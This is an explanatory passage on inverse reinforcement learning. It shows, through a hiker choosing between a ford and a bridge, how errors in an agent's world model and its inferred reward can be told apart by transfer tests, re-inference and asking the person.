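The flawed world model and the inferred reward hide each other's errors, so a test of the goal has to separate them. One way is to predict what the person will do in a place with different dynamics, where the agent's model is reliable and the candidate goals imply different behaviour. If the agent overrated a second ford in the same way as the first, the distaste it wrongly inferred would pass the test again.

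Suppose someone lays paving across the ford, so that the hiker and the agent can both see it is safe. As with the stepping stones, an agent that thinks she dislikes wading by 4 predicts an even split, while a neutral hiker will ford 98% of the time. The probability that she fords on all of her first five visits is only 3% if she has the goal the agent inferred, but 91% if she is neutral. Five observations can therefore expose the mistake, whereas 10,000 crossings at the unpaved ford would only have made the agent more confident in it.

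*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a systematic way to choose such places when their dynamics are known. It measures how much the person's best behaviour in each environment would change if the reward changed. If everyone would take the ford however they felt about wading, the measure is close to zero and the place is not worth visiting. The method first visits every environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

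A failed prediction doesn't prove that the world model was wrong, because a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly may not transfer even to a slightly different environment. Skalse and Abate prove the same for a change in the discount, so a prediction could also fail because the person has become more patient. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward does transfer. Demonstrations under two sufficiently different transition laws can again be enough, while demonstrations under one law can support transfer only to slightly different laws. An agent that has watched people at a single river should therefore expect some predictions to fail because the reward is ambiguous, even if its world model is correct.

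### Inferring the goal again

After engineers correct a world model, they can infer the reward again from the same recorded choices. When trials show that the ford works half the time, the hiker's inferred distaste for wading falls from 4 to 0. Her predicted choices stay the same, with the bridge at 73%, so the correction changes only the inferred goal. Engineers can also test this before correcting the model, by altering a doubtful prediction and measuring how far the inferred goal moves. Each change of ten percentage points in the ford's predicted success rate shifts the inferred distaste for wading by 1.

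The new goal can be less accurate than the old one if the hiker shares the mistake that engineers have just corrected in the agent's world model. The agent inferred her taste for wading correctly when it had the same false belief about the ford as she did, but infers it incorrectly after the correction.

Comparing goals inferred over short and long horizons can expose compounding error. Suppose a neutral hiker faces lines of stones of different lengths, and the agent again overrates each step by two percentage points:

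| Stones in the crossing | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distaste inferred because of the model's error | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Distaste if she really disliked setting out by 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Distaste if she really disliked each step by 0.13 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The growing distaste rules out a fixed dislike of setting out, but it looks a lot like a real dislike of every step. It would take many crossings to distinguish that dislike from an error in the model, whereas a few hundred recorded steps would show that the model is wrong about the stones. The pattern is therefore more useful as a reason to check the model than as evidence about the hiker.

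Inferring the goal with several models works best when the models don't share data. A model based on the depth and speed of the water could make other mistakes, but it would not overrate a ford's safety merely because the recorded hikers had avoided dangerous fords.

### Asking the person and combining the tests

The agent can also ask the hiker which way she would go if the ford were paved. Her answer tests the inferred goal in a case where the rival explanations predict different choices. It is weaker evidence than her behaviour, because people don't always predict their own choices well. Asking her how often she thinks the present ford can be crossed is also useful.

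No single test identifies why the agent inferred a distaste of 4, but together they can:

| Reason for the inferred distaste | Successes in ten trial fordings | Bridge use if the ford is paved | Her estimate of the present ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| She really dislikes wading by 4 | about 9 | 50% | 90% |
| The agent's model overrates the ford | about 5 | 2% | 50% |
| She underrates the ford | about 9 | 2% | 50% |

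The trials show whether the agent was wrong about the river (second row), but they can't distinguish a hiker who really dislikes the ford (first row) from one who is mistaken about the river (third row). Her choices after the ford is paved identify a real dislike, though not which of the two was wrong about the river. Ten trials and a handful of crossings at the paved ford are enough to tell all three rows apart. If the hiker takes the bridge purely out of habit, she will keep using it 73% of the time after the paving, which fits none of the rows. Distinguishing that rate from an even split would take about 20 crossings.
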